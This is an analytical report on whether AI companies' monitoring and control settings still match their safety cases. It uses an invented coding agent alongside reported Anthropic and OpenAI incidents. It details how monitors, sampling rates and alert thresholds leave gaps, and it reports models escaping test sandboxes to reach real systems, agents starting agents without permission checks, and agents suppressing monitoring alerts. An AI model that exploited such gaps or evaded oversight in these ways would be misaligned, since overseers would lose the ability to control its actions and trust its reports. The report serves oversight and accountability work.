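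The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI received 33% and Google DeepMind 20%. A company that matched the best existing framework on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

Companies did worse at checking whether their safeguards still worked than at checking what their models could do. Anthropic and OpenAI scored highest on the safeguard criteria, at 43% each, and six companies scored 10% or less. No company scored above 10% for setting measurable minimum standards for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around a model's refusals. Without such a standard, staff who see that a safeguard has weakened can't tell whether it is still strong enough.

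Google DeepMind wrote in its framework that safety cases and mitigations "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". Stelling and colleagues considered this the most explicit reference to monitoring safeguards in any of the frameworks and scored it 50%. They also quoted it as an example of the company's reliance on discretionary phrasing. The sentence doesn't specify which findings would make an update necessary or who would decide. In a February 2025 post, Google DeepMind (2025) had been firmer, saying that it would continue to review and update its safeguards and safety case after deployment.

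Under version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, from April 2026, a later version of a model needs a new assessment if it has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and the increase "could materially undermine the justification" for accepting the risk. Staff check for such gains after each round of post-training. The risk management process described in the framework has no equivalent test for safeguards. Staff assess the mitigations for models that reach certain capability levels, with a safety case at the higher levels, but a later change to the monitoring is not listed as a reason to repeat the assessment. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the update an improvement overall but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with limited external accountability.

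The ratings are limited because they depend on how detailed a company's framework is, regardless of how careful the company is in practice. Raters also need some judgment to decide whether a criterion is "partially" or "moderately" met. SaferAI, which produced the study, had helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third.

The scores also predate this year's revisions. Anthropic's 2025 policy contained a clause similar to an operating limit. For some deployments, it required the company to "pre-specify empirical evidence" that the system was within the accepted range of risk and to define a process for regular review. According to AINews' *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports*, Version 3.0 replaced that policy in February 2026 and introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic would publish every three to six months.

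Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has the strongest sentence about changing safeguards in any of these documents. It allows the details of Anthropic's protections against chemical and biological weapons to change, but the measures must remain "equally or more robust". For sabotage by a misaligned model, which control safety cases address, Anthropic promises only to describe its monitoring practices and the overall level of risk in its Risk Reports. If it raised an alert threshold the day after publishing a report, readers might not learn of the change for up to six months.

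### Five changes to the coding agent

Suppose the coding agent's company sells the agent's underlying model in Europe, has signed the Code, and has adopted clauses like those of the three companies. Its Model Report relies on the monitoring to show that the risk is acceptable.

**The alert threshold rises.** Engineers complain that the monitor holds up too much of their code, so its operator raises the threshold from 70 to 75. At 75, the monitor flags 170 of the 200 staged sessions instead of 180, and reviewers recognise 162 of those as harmful. That result supports a success rate of only about 76% with 95% confidence, below the 80% the company claims.

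No clause mentions alert thresholds. The Code's general rule about an undermined justification ought to apply, because the evidence no longer supports the claim, but someone would first have to do the calculation. In practice, the person who raised the threshold would decide whether a loss of five points is material, and could honestly conclude that it isn't.

**Reviewer hours fall.** To save money, a manager cuts the reviewers' time from 80 hours a week to 60. Sixty hours is enough to review 180 sessions, but an ordinary week has 210, including false alarms, random samples and staged tests. None of the update clauses mentions staffing. A separate part of the Code requires senior management to oversee whether the people who manage risk have adequate staff, money and computing power. That might be a reason to object to the cut, but it doesn't require a new evaluation. The manager may not know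 that the safety case depends on those hours.

**Traffic doubles.** The agent now runs 20,000 sessions a week, and the reviewers would need to read about 410 of them but can read only 240. The Code's clause on a material change in use might apply. A lawyer could argue either that doubling the use is a material change or that engineers are using the agent in the same way as before. OpenAI's wording would apply only if the company found that the risk had materially increased, and Google DeepMind's test would not apply, since the model has no new capabilities. The traffic grew as individual engineers started more sessions, so probably nobody decided to double it.

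**A cheaper model replaces the monitor.** The Code's strictest rule requires a full assessment before a change to the model on the market is released. Here that is the agent's model, which has not changed. The clause on less effective safeguards would apply if the cheaper monitor turned out to be worse, but it does not require the company to find out. Anthropic's promise to keep protections "equally or more robust" would be a better rule, because anyone who wanted to replace the monitor would have to show that the new one was at least as good, but Anthropic made that promise about weapons safeguards. For this monitor, the team that pays for the computing power would probably decide.

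**The agent moves to a new kind of work.** It now maintains live databases instead of proposing code. This is the clearest of the five cases. The Code's examples include a material change in use and access to additional tools. OpenAI's clause would be hard to avoid too, because a 24-hour wait for new code doesn't protect a database that the agent can alter directly. Anthropic's threshold for sabotage risk also depends partly on how heavily people rely on a model and how much access it has to sensitive assets. Google DeepMind's test for a new capability assessment would not apply, since the model is the same. The company still judges whether the change is material, but its safety staff are more likely to hear of it because the agent needs new permissions.

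The company's own operating limits would give nearly the opposite results. A threshold of 75 is outside the permitted range of 68 to 70. With 60 reviewer hours, the traffic limit falls to 7,875 sessions a week, below the current traffic of 10,000. Doubled traffic would exceed even the old limit of 10,500. The plan for approved monitor updates excludes a monitor built on a different model. But none of the limits restricts the kind of work the agent does, so database maintenance could begin without breaching any. The company needs both the limits and a clause on new uses.

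### How OpenAI changed the safeguards on a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company gave staff limited access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. During this monitored use, the model took unwanted actions that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured, and the company paused access.

Staff then rebuilt the safeguards. They wrote new evaluations based on the failures, trained the model to follow its instructions in long sessions, and added a monitor that assesses the whole session instead of each action separately. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume it if the alarm was false.

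To test the new monitoring, staff replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and staff judged all the missed misbehaviour to be low in severity. OpenAI acknowledges that the replays were imperfect, because the model may not attempt the same thing twice and staff could not reconstruct every environment exactly. Based on this test, the company restored limited access.

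The first version of the safeguards was deliberately conservative. After restoring access, OpenAI kept tuning the system to reduce unnecessary interruptions, in its words "without weakening the safeguards". It did not publish how many cases it replayed, the share of misbehaviour caught, or how many interruptions there were before and after the tuning. It also did not say whether staff repeated the replay after the tuning. They may well have, but none of the update clauses clearly required it.

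The tuning resembles raising the coding agent's threshold, although OpenAI may have reduced interruptions another way. A better monitor can produce fewer false alarms and still catch as much. Fewer interruptions might also make users take the remaining ones more seriously, but the medical research on alert fatigue is too inconsistent to rely on here. So the lower number of interruptions does not show whether the safeguards became weaker, became stronger or stayed the same.

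OpenAI could find out more by running the earlier and the tuned monitor on recordings of the original sessions and listing every case that the earlier monitor caught and the tuned one missed. Using recordings removes the randomness of a replay. If the earlier monitor caught 20 cases and the tuned one missed none of them, the tuned monitor could still be missing up to 14% of what the earlier one would catch, at 95% confidence. That bound also assumes that the people who tuned the monitor had not worked from those 20 cases, so OpenAI would need some cases that they had never seen.

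OpenAI cannot tell from recordings whether users respond well to a pause. It would need to stage some misbehaviour in ordinary sessions and count how often users stopped it before and after the tuning. It could also run the earlier monitor in the background, without letting it interrupt anyone, and have staff read the sessions that only the earlier monitor would have paused. If those sessions were all harmless, the tuning probably removed only false alarms.

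OpenAI also reports that it has observed no serious circumvention of the safeguards since it began restoring access several weeks earlier. This is some evidence against gross failures. But OpenAI would learn of many problems through the monitor it was tuning, so if the monitor missed more, OpenAI would also see fewer problems.

### Many small changes

Repeating the full evaluation after every change would take a lot of reviewers' time. In the coding agent's test, reviewers read 180 flagged sessions, which takes 60 hours at 20 minutes each. A company that adjusted its monitoring every week would use most of its reviewers' time on tests. It might also put off improvements to avoid the work, leaving a monitor with a known fault in place for longer. Buhl and colleagues similarly argue that highly specific commitments in frameworks may be inappropriate for future systems, because safeguards are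 changing so quickly.

Small changes can add up to a large one. Suppose the company makes ten changes, and each causes the controls to miss one in 100 of the harmful sessions they would otherwise have stopped. The first change lowers the success rate from 85.5% to 84.6%, which hardly anyone would call material. After all ten, the rate is about 77%, and the claim of at least 80% is false.

Testing each change separately would not reveal the total drop. To have an 80% chance of detecting the first drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the company would have to stage more than 20,000 sessions before the change and another 20,000 after it. To detect the total drop with the same reliability, it would need only about 280 sessions before the first change and 280 after the last. So the company should make its main comparison with the original tested configuration, not with the previous version.

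Between full evaluations, quicker checks can test particular changes. The simplest is to rerun a fixed test set of recorded sessions that staff have already labelled as harmful or harmless. For the coding agent, this could be the 200 staged sessions and several thousand ordinary ones. A computer can score them all overnight, and because the sessions are the same each time, any difference in the scores must come from the monitor or its settings.

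Staff should look at the individual sessions as well as the total. A new monitor might flag 180 of the 200, as the old one did, but miss ten that the old one caught and catch ten that it missed. If the ten newly missed sessions all involved the same kind of sabotage, the company would have a new gap in its monitoring even though the detection rate hadn't changed.

| Change | Cheaper check | When a fuller test is needed |
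|---|---|---|
| Reviewer hours or traffic | Recalculate the workload from the known rate of alerts | Reviewers have to work faster than they did in the tests |
| Alert threshold | Count the recorded scores above the new threshold | The number of alerts changes enough to affect the reviewers |
| Monitor | Rescore the fixed set, then run the old and new monitors side by side for a week | The fixed set has influenced the design of the new monitor |
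| Agent's underlying model | Rescore new recordings of ordinary work to check the false-alarm rate | Always, because the harmful recordings came from the old model |
| Kind of work | None | Always, because the staged sessions do not cover the new work |

These checks are consistent with the Code, which does not require a company to repeat the parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. A company could also list changes to thresholds, monitors and staffing as trigger points for its lighter-touch evaluations. The Code's examples of trigger points do not include safeguards, but the Code does not limit companies to those examples.

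A fixed set of test sessions becomes less useful as staff adjust the monitor to it, so the company should hide some sessions from them and replace part of the set regularly. When it replaces sessions, it should run the old and new ones together at least once. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether a change in the result came from the monitor or from easier tests.

The company must also decide how large a drop in performance it can accept before it has to run a full evaluation. For the coding agent, it can accept very little. The 171 successes out of 200 are just enough to support the claim of 80% with 95% confidence. If a rerun of the fixed set showed that changes to the monitor had turned two of those successes into failures, the remaining 169 would be too few.

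A larger original test would leave more room for small changes. With 1,000 staged sessions and the same success rate, the company could lose about 30 of its 855 successes and still support the claim. Reviewers would have to read about 900 flagged sessions, which would take 300 hours, or nearly four weeks of their combined working time.

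## How internal deployments differ from what was tested

The invented coding agent has one monitor and one route for its code to go live, so its company can list the tested configuration in a short table. But a large AI developer uses the same model in many places, including engineers' coding tools, training runs, capability tests and the platforms where contractors rate its answers. Each place may have its own monitoring, and evidence from one doesn't automatically apply to the others.

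A deployed configuration can become less strict than the tested one for ordinary reasons. An engineer sets up a new tool and nobody connects it to the monitor. A team monitors only a small sample of activity to save computing power. Staff leave alerts waiting because pausing a run causes delay. Researchers switch off safeguards to find out what a model can do, and staff start using a new model before anyone has repeated the tests on it. A safety case may already allow for some of these differences, and those do not make its claim false.

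### Workloads outside the monitor's coverage

OpenAI has reported that less than 0.1% of its internal coding-agent traffic went unmonitored. At that rate, the invented agent's monitor would miss fewer than ten of its 10,000 sessions a week, well within the company's coverage limit of 99.5%. But the 0.1% figure covers only coding-agent traffic. Training runs and evaluations that don't go through the coding agents could all be unmonitored without changing it.

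Until August 2026, some of OpenAI's research was not monitored. In its post on pacing that month, OpenAI said it had focused monitoring on internal deployments of frontier models and on frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest workloads. It had not extended monitoring to all training and inference with tools. (Inference means running a trained model to produce output.) The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began in evaluations that apparently fell into this gap, with no monitors running on them. The figure for coding agents could still have been accurate at the time.

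The August rules require staff to monitor every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation that involves tools, if the model is at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, then extended the requirement to all of Astra's inference with tools.

| Activity | Models less capable than Sol | Sol and models of similar capability | Astra |
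|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools | Outside the rule | Monitoring required | Monitoring required |
| Other inference with tools | Outside the rule | Outside the rule | Monitoring required |
| Activity without tools | Outside the rule | Outside the rule | Outside the rule |

OpenAI may still monitor activity that the rule leaves out, as it already did with its coding agents. The rule's limits are reasonable because a model without tools has fewer ways to cause harm directly. But someone must judge whether each new model is as capable as Sol, and a team that underestimates its model could leave an evaluation unmonitored without knowingly breaking the rule.

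The company also had to find the workloads that needed better protection. Immediately after the incident, it paused frontier models in its research clusters if they could run code or use tools with access to the internet. Staff then examined the workloads one at a time and decided which could safely resume. In mid-August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure environments, with safety and alignment research first in the queue. Pausing workloads before reviewing them is disruptive, but it keeps any forgotten workload off until someone asks to restart it.

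In September 2026, an OpenAI agent again got past its restrictions. This time monitoring was on and raised an alert within minutes. That fits the view that missing coverage was a large part of the problem in July, but two incidents can't establish it. OpenAI had tightened its other security controls in between, and its staff were presumably paying closer attention.

Anthropic has also had gaps in its monitoring. Its August 2026 risk report covers the period up to 15 July. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarises one incident from the report, in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Neither Anthropic's logging nor its automated monitoring covered this employee's AI use. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents without the usual permission checks, and one of these deleted many jobs.

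Staff learned about the unmonitored agents only because of the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete its own jobs and made a mistake, but because the agents were unmonitored, it has no record that could confirm this or show how serious the incident was. According to the commentary, Anthropic now has controls that would very likely have prevented agents from skipping the permission checks, though its monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

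Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes a more general remedy. The company was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Such a control acts before the agent starts, like the coding agent's check on its monitor version, so it doesn't depend on every employee knowing the rules.

The longest published gap concerns a safeguard against misuse. Anthropic has classifiers meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's commentary *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that, from May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on the conversations of contractors who rate and label the models' answers. It adds that about 50,000 people had access without the classifiers, and that the setting that turned them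 off also turned off the logging of their flags.

Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept. The search flagged 62 that did not come from deliberate safety testing, and staff found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. That result is reassuring, but the problem still went unnoticed for 11 months. A safeguard that is off produces no flags, just like one that is on and finds nothing wrong. The coding agent's company can tell the two apart because it compares the model servers' records with the monitor's every day. The first comparison would show if a whole group of sessions was missing from the monitor.

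### Lower sampling rates

A workload can count as covered even if the monitor reads very little of it. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's description of its internal monitoring, which uses two models to read activity after it has happened. Claude Opus 4.6 reads only completions (the monitored model's output) that contain extended thinking (the model's written reasoning). Claude Opus 4.8 also reads the prompts. How much each model reads depends on where the traffic comes from.

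| Internal traffic | Read by Opus 4.6 | Read by Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The most common agent software | All completions with extended thinking | 25% of exchanges with a potentially impactful tool call, for coding agents |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 5% of completions with extended thinking | 0.2% |
| All traffic | No general sample | 0.02%, though not consistently |
| Anything that Opus 4.6 flags | Already read | All |

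These rates cover most internal users but exclude some forms of non-coding use, most of which Anthropic logs. The company acknowledges other weaknesses but describes them only in the unredacted report.

The 0.2% sampling rate applies to one monitor and one kind of traffic, and some of that traffic also has a 5% chance of being sampled for the other monitor. The commentary wrongly treats all four cyber incidents that led to Anthropic's higher risk rating as part of the traffic sampled at 0.2%. Anthropic located the three it reported on 30 July in a third party's environment, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported the fourth from its own testing, so a sampling rate for internal traffic doesn't explain any of them.

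The unit of sampling matters as much as the percentage. Anthropic's rates refer to prompts and completions, and an agent may produce hundreds of completions in one session. If software picks each completion independently with a probability of 0.2%, a session with 500 completions has about a 63% chance of having at least one sampled. But if the harmful part takes up only three completions, the chance of sampling any of those is about 0.6%. The coding agent's company samples whole sessions, so its reviewers see everything in each sampled session.

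Anthropic's safety argument accounts for partial monitoring coverage. Anthropic argues that a model would probably need many attempts to cause serious harm, that some would occur in monitored traffic, and that staff would notice at least one and respond in time. This reasoning makes the most sense for reversible harm, and Anthropic has a separate argument about irreversible harm, such as a model copying itself to outside computers.

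The argument also depends on where the attempts take place. If monitors and reviewers together recognise 80% of the harmful exchanges they read, they would almost certainly catch at least one of 20 independent attempts at a sampling rate of 25%, but would have only about a 3% chance of doing so at 0.2%. The average sampling rate across the company doesn't show where attempts would occur, so a safety case built on repeated attempts needs separate evidence that a misaligned model would make them in the well-covered traffic.

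thezvi has a related objection. Anthropic leaves out steps in which the model makes no tool call, on the theory that they cannot be dangerous. A model could still use such steps to plan, or to persuade the person it is working with. He recommends giving every output some small chance of review, however harmless it looks. The 0.02% sample of all traffic comes close to this, and Anthropic could presumably make it consistent at little cost.

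The obvious reason to sample is to save computing power. OpenAI's computing overhead is roughly 20%, though it varies widely between workloads. If the overhead fell in proportion to the share read, a company that read a quarter of its activity would have an overhead of about 5%, and one that read 0.2% would have almost none.

OpenAI avoids sampling at the first stage of monitoring by having lightweight classifiers check every token, the small unit in which a model produces text. The classifiers pass possible problems to more expensive automated investigators. The cost of such a system also depends on the alert threshold, because fewer alerts mean fewer investigations. A team that has to cut its computing bill could therefore raise the threshold and still truthfully report that it monitors every token.

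### What reaches a person

After sampling, a second stage at Anthropic removes common false positives and summarises what is left. Researchers then read about 50 trajectories (records of what an agent did during a task) a week. According to thezvi, the second stage cuts false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two of the reported cases it also discards most of the true positives.

That loss can change the conclusion of a safety case. If a monitor flagged 90% of staged attacks and the next stage discarded 55% of those flags, only about 40% of the attacks would reach a person. A safety case that quoted the 90% would be reporting the performance of the monitor alone, which cannot stop an attack by itself.

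GovAI, an AI governance research institute, pointed out in *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* that Anthropic had reported how often its monitors flagged synthetic attack transcripts (records made for testing), but not how often those transcripts survived the later filters. The figures that thezvi describes appear to fill part of this gap.

OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI points out that outsiders can learn little from this if employees notice only the obvious cases. Suppose half of all harmful sessions are obvious, and the monitor catches all of those but only 40% of the others. The monitor would then flag every harmful session that employees flagged and still miss 30% of all harmful sessions.

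Published rates also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's risk report appeared on 14 August with figures for the period up to 15 July. By 31 August, the company had expanded its monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use with frontier models. This was an improvement, and Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to increase coverage, but a reader relying on the report in September would have had the wrong configuration.

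Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development when its models can automate much of AI research, and to have AI systems analyse the logs for security threats and for worrying behaviour by people or models. The company calls this an "eyes on everything" state. thezvi thinks that Anthropic is not close to completing the set of safeguards that includes this one, and that even the full set would not be enough.

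### Alerts that wait

An alert may reach the right people too late to help. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes, but the clock starts only when its monitoring system surfaces a problem, so any earlier delay adds to that time. Likely violations of a critical security boundary go to the safety, security and research teams, with a further 30 minutes to rule out a real problem. If doubt remains, the rule calls for a pause, which rightly puts the burden of proof on showing that there is no real problem.

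An agent working at machine speed could still do a great deal in the hour that the two steps may take. A safety case could rely on these targets if the harm develops over days or if something else holds back the agent's work, as the 24-hour wait does for the coding agent, but not if the action takes effect at once.

In cyber evaluations, Anthropic now blocks flagged actions before they run. After the July incidents, it built a classifier that looks for unexpected internet access and for attempts to probe aggressively or escape a testing environment. When the classifier flags an action, it also ends the task and alerts a person. A false alarm ends a test run, which is acceptable because staff can repeat it, but engineers would probably object if the same rule ended their working sessions several times a day.

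By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. These environments are the tasks and simulated settings in which a model practises during reinforcement learning, and a faulty one may reward the model for cheating. Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments and people decided what to do about each one, but the flags arrived faster than people could handle them.

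In April, Anthropic froze all changes to these environments for about a month. During the freeze, staff flagged more than 10% of the environments then in use and put them back only after fixing them. The company also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training too long. It has been tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

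This system was for quality control of training rather than for catching an agent's sabotage, but like the coding agent's controls, it relied on automated monitors to raise flags and people to judge them. The monitors' detection rate would not have revealed the growing queue or the wrong dismissals. A company has to measure those separately, for instance by counting overdue decisions and having a second person recheck a sample of dismissed alerts.

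### Safeguards switched off for measurement

To find out whether a model could carry out a serious cyberattack, researchers have to let it try. If its safeguards stay on, a low score may mean only that the model refused or that a classifier blocked it. Researchers therefore test versions with weaker safeguards than the one customers use.

For this reason, the models in both sets of incidents that Anthropic discussed on 31 August were running without their cyber safeguards. In the incidents of 30 July, a mistake in a third party's environment had also left internet access open, and Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In AISI's tests, the evaluators had deliberately given the model internet access. The commentary reports that AISI ran one challenge 122 times with several models between 25 and 28 July, and that ten of the runs led to unauthorised action against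 real targets.

Switching off one safeguard is less dangerous if the others are strong. Three independent layers that each miss one attempt in ten would together miss only one in 1,000. With two of them off, the third would miss one in ten. Anthropic concluded that it had largely been relying on a single layer, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but mostly it had used automated systems to review only a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

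Anthropic then checked its own recent evaluations of unreleased models for similar problems. In evaluations that used its sandbox tools, which isolate a model from other systems, it found no case of a model breaking out to reach outside resources. It did find that models had made use of various configuration mistakes, none of which compromised a system outside the sandbox. Such a review compares the intended configuration with the actual one after an evaluation has run, and Anthropic began this one only after the incidents.

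OpenAI's protections also differ between research, internal deployment and external deployment. The following table combines its November account of how it manages risk with its earlier posts.

| Stage | Main protections that OpenAI has described | Review before this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated environments, restricted internet access, and monitoring of the workloads named in the August rules | No separate review described in the November account |
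| Internal deployment | Monitoring of all deployments that use tools | A review before the model leaves research |
| External deployment | Refusals trained into the model, classifiers that detect misuse, and later detection of harmful use | A further review before release |

Evidence from one stage may be of little use at another. OpenAI reported in September that, in its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. That result matters to the external deployment but has no bearing on an evaluation with refusals removed. A control safety case would not count it anyway, because such a case assumes the worst about the model. The case does count classifiers outside the model, so switching them off removes part of the argument.

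OpenAI believes, based on its own retrospective tests, that the production safeguards in use at the time of the Hugging Face incident would have prevented it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). If it is right, the company had adequate safeguards but was not using them where the incident began, so further evidence that they worked in production would not have helped.

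A safety case can allow for such tests by describing a separate evaluation mode. American operators may run a reactor for a limited time with one emergency generator if they meet certain conditions, and an AI developer could likewise permit reduced safeguards only when other restrictions are tighter. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to isolate cyber tests from the internet by default and to verify this before every evaluation. It also asks them to use a monitor that alerts a person and ends the exercise if the model goes outside its permitted scope. For tests that need the internet, Anthropic works with the evaluators to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes wrong.

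### A newer model than the one tested

Companies often use their newest models internally before releasing them, and they never release some of them. Anthropic's August report covers an internal model called Model 2, which the company describes as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, a model it offers only by invitation. Anthropic now reviews such models before using them internally, but this review is much shorter than the one for its full risk reports. The company acknowledges that the evidence for the shorter review comes mostly or entirely from older checkpoints, which are versions saved earlier in training.

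Some difference between the tested model and the deployed one is hard to avoid. Training continues while staff run their tests, so the results always describe a slightly older version. Waiting for complete results on the final version would delay its use, and some problems appear only in real work, as OpenAI found with its long-running model. thezvi nevertheless argues that if internal use poses the greatest danger, the main review should happen before the model is widely used internally.

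The value of the older evidence depends on how different the new model is, and different measures can give different answers. On one general capability index, Model 2 is only 1.5 points ahead, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress. On a test of whether models can diagnose problems that Anthropic's researchers had solved, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. The first result might not trigger a rule that requires new tests after a material gain in capability, but the second probably would. The second measure seems more relevant for a model that will do research inside the company.

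Anthropic responded by starting with a limited deployment in places with better controls. The running configuration is stricter than usual during this period, which partly makes up for the missing evidence. The coding agent's company could do the same with a new underlying model by giving it 500 sessions a week and having people read every one. At 20 minutes a session, this would take about 167 hours a week, twice what the company's reviewers have, so even a small trial would need extra staff or fewer sessions.

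The monitor may also be older than the agent. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 read the activity of models that include Mythos 5 and Model 2. Staff know an older monitor's behaviour better and may have more reason to trust it, but its detection rate was measured on particular agents. If a new agent writes longer or less familiar records, the rate may change even if the monitor, its threshold and its coverage stay the same.

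### Proven mismatches and accepted differences

To prove that a running configuration invalidated a safety case, an outsider needs to know both the setting assumed in the safety case and the different setting actually used. Companies have mostly published one or the other.

| Case | Known difference | What the safety argument assumed | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's contractor conversations | Bioweapon classifiers off for 11 months | Working classifiers | Proven mismatch in a safeguard against misuse |
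| Cyber evaluations that Anthropic reported on 30 July | Internet access left open | An environment without internet access | Proven mismatch in containment |
| Unmonitored agents on Anthropic's sensitive cluster | No monitoring and no permission checks | Coverage that was incomplete, to an unknown extent | Missing checks were unintended; the monitoring gap may have been allowed for |
| Anthropic's 0.2% sampling rate | Monitor reads very little of some traffic | The same rate, which the August report states | Accepted difference |
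| Model 2 | Evidence from older checkpoints | The same limitation, which Anthropic acknowledges | Accepted difference |
| OpenAI's evaluations before August | Some had no monitoring | No published safety case for them | Cannot be determined |

The contractor case is the clearest because Anthropic corrected its conclusion. In August, it raised its February rating of the corresponding risk from "very low" to "low". It also raised its rating for misalignment, but attributed that change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. It had not identified a particular assumption as false, and according to thezvi it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low".

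A difference can be a problem even when the company has acknowledged and accepted it. Anthropic disclosed the 0.2% rate and accounted for partial coverage, so nobody can accuse it of running a looser system than it described. But the rate may still be too low, depending on how many attempts a misaligned model would make and where. A company could avoid mismatches by assuming very little monitoring in its safety case, but it would then need other support for its claim.

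Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies themselves, mainly Anthropic and OpenAI. GovAI knew of no other developer, including Google DeepMind, that had published information about offline monitoring. The other developers may have just as many gaps, since Anthropic and OpenAI look worse partly because they investigated and published what they found.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR, an outside evaluator, found previously unknown vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring. It also links recent incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI to weak internal monitoring and containment.

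GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of output they monitor in each type of deployment, along with the share of synthetic attacks that the monitor sends to human review. Outsiders could then at least see that a coverage figure of 99.9% for coding agents does not apply to evaluations, but they would still need the values that the safety case assumed. The coding agent's company could publish a table with its 99.5% coverage limit for coding agents next to the lowest daily figure of the past month, and the same two figures for evaluations and training runs. A blank entry would show where the company had no limit.

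## Who can check or enforce the settings

People can still exceed a published limit. In two of the changes at the coding agent's company, an engineer raises the alert threshold from 70 to 75, and a manager cuts the reviewers' time from 80 hours a week to 60. Colleagues, regulators, courts or outside assessors could object if they learn of the change and can point to a rule against it. A raised threshold usually leaves a trace in software, but a cut in reviewers' hours may appear only in a budget.

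### Controls inside the company

Engineers who are waiting for the agent's code benefit from a higher threshold, so the company should give the monitor to a team that does not report to the head of engineering. An engineer who wants a higher threshold would then have to persuade that team. This does little to protect the reviewers' hours, because a manager can cut them without changing the monitor, and the monitoring team may have its own budget to meet.

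A required sign-off helps if the person who signs knows what the safety case assumes. Two engineers with the same backlog could approve a threshold of 75 within minutes. An approver who had to recalculate the claim first would find that the evidence now supports a success rate of only about 76%, below the promised 80%. The sign-off also has to cover staffing, which doesn't normally pass through a software team's approval system.

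According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic has acknowledged that it occasionally updates the filters that narrow down its monitors' flags without evaluating how many true detections the new filters discard. A sign-off should catch this kind of change.

A log of configuration changes would immediately show the new threshold, the time of the change, and the engineer's name. It would not show the cut in hours unless the company treats reviewer hours as a setting and records the hours actually worked. The agents must not be able to alter the log or the settings. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts.

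The coding agent's automatic stop checks the threshold every hour and would hold all code if the threshold were 75. This works only if the engineer who can edit the threshold cannot also edit the permitted range.

The stops respond less predictably to the cut in hours. Sixty hours is enough to review 180 of the week's 210 sessions. About 110 of the 210 are alerts and staged tests, and reviewers who put those first would still finish them on time, so the stop for overdue alerts would not trigger. But they would have time for only about 70 of the 100 random samples, which breaches a different limit. The traffic limit would also respond to the cut, but only if someone updates the number of reviewers in the system from two to one and a half.

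OpenAI has published parts of several of these controls. Its Preparedness Framework requires approval and documentation for changes to its systems, its training guidelines recommend vetoes and automatic pauses, and its Control Room can cut off a research job. As OpenAI has described them, though, the vetoes apply to training runs and the Control Room acts on a job's authorisation, and neither is tied to changes to alert thresholds or reviewers' hours. The chief executive, who has the final say on safeguards, also has an interest in finishing the models.

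### What the law enforces

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It also prohibits the developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance or how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

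SB 53 also covers internal use. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, the framework must describe how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own models. The largest developers must also send summaries of these assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule. An earlier version of the bill would have required these reports to be public, but companies opposed the requirement and the legislature dropped it. A single adviser in the office reviews the reports and cannot order a company to change anything.

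| Law | Date | Main duty | When a threshold of 75 would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Comply with the published framework; report on risk from internal use | If the framework fixes the threshold, or a result that depends on it |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Nearly identical text on internal use | Probably the same, unless the state adds more detailed rules |
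| Illinois' SB 315 | Audits from January 2028 | A yearly independent audit of compliance | The same, but with an auditor who might notice |
| EU AI Act | Enforcement since August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks from the most capable models | If the change leaves those risks inadequately controlled |

A company's duty to comply with its framework does not protect a setting that the framework leaves out. Suppose the coding agent's company has written in its framework that it monitors its internal agents and that people review suspicious activity. Both statements are still true at a threshold of 75 with 60 hours of review. If the framework had committed the company to a threshold between 68 and 70, the engineer's change would put the company in breach.

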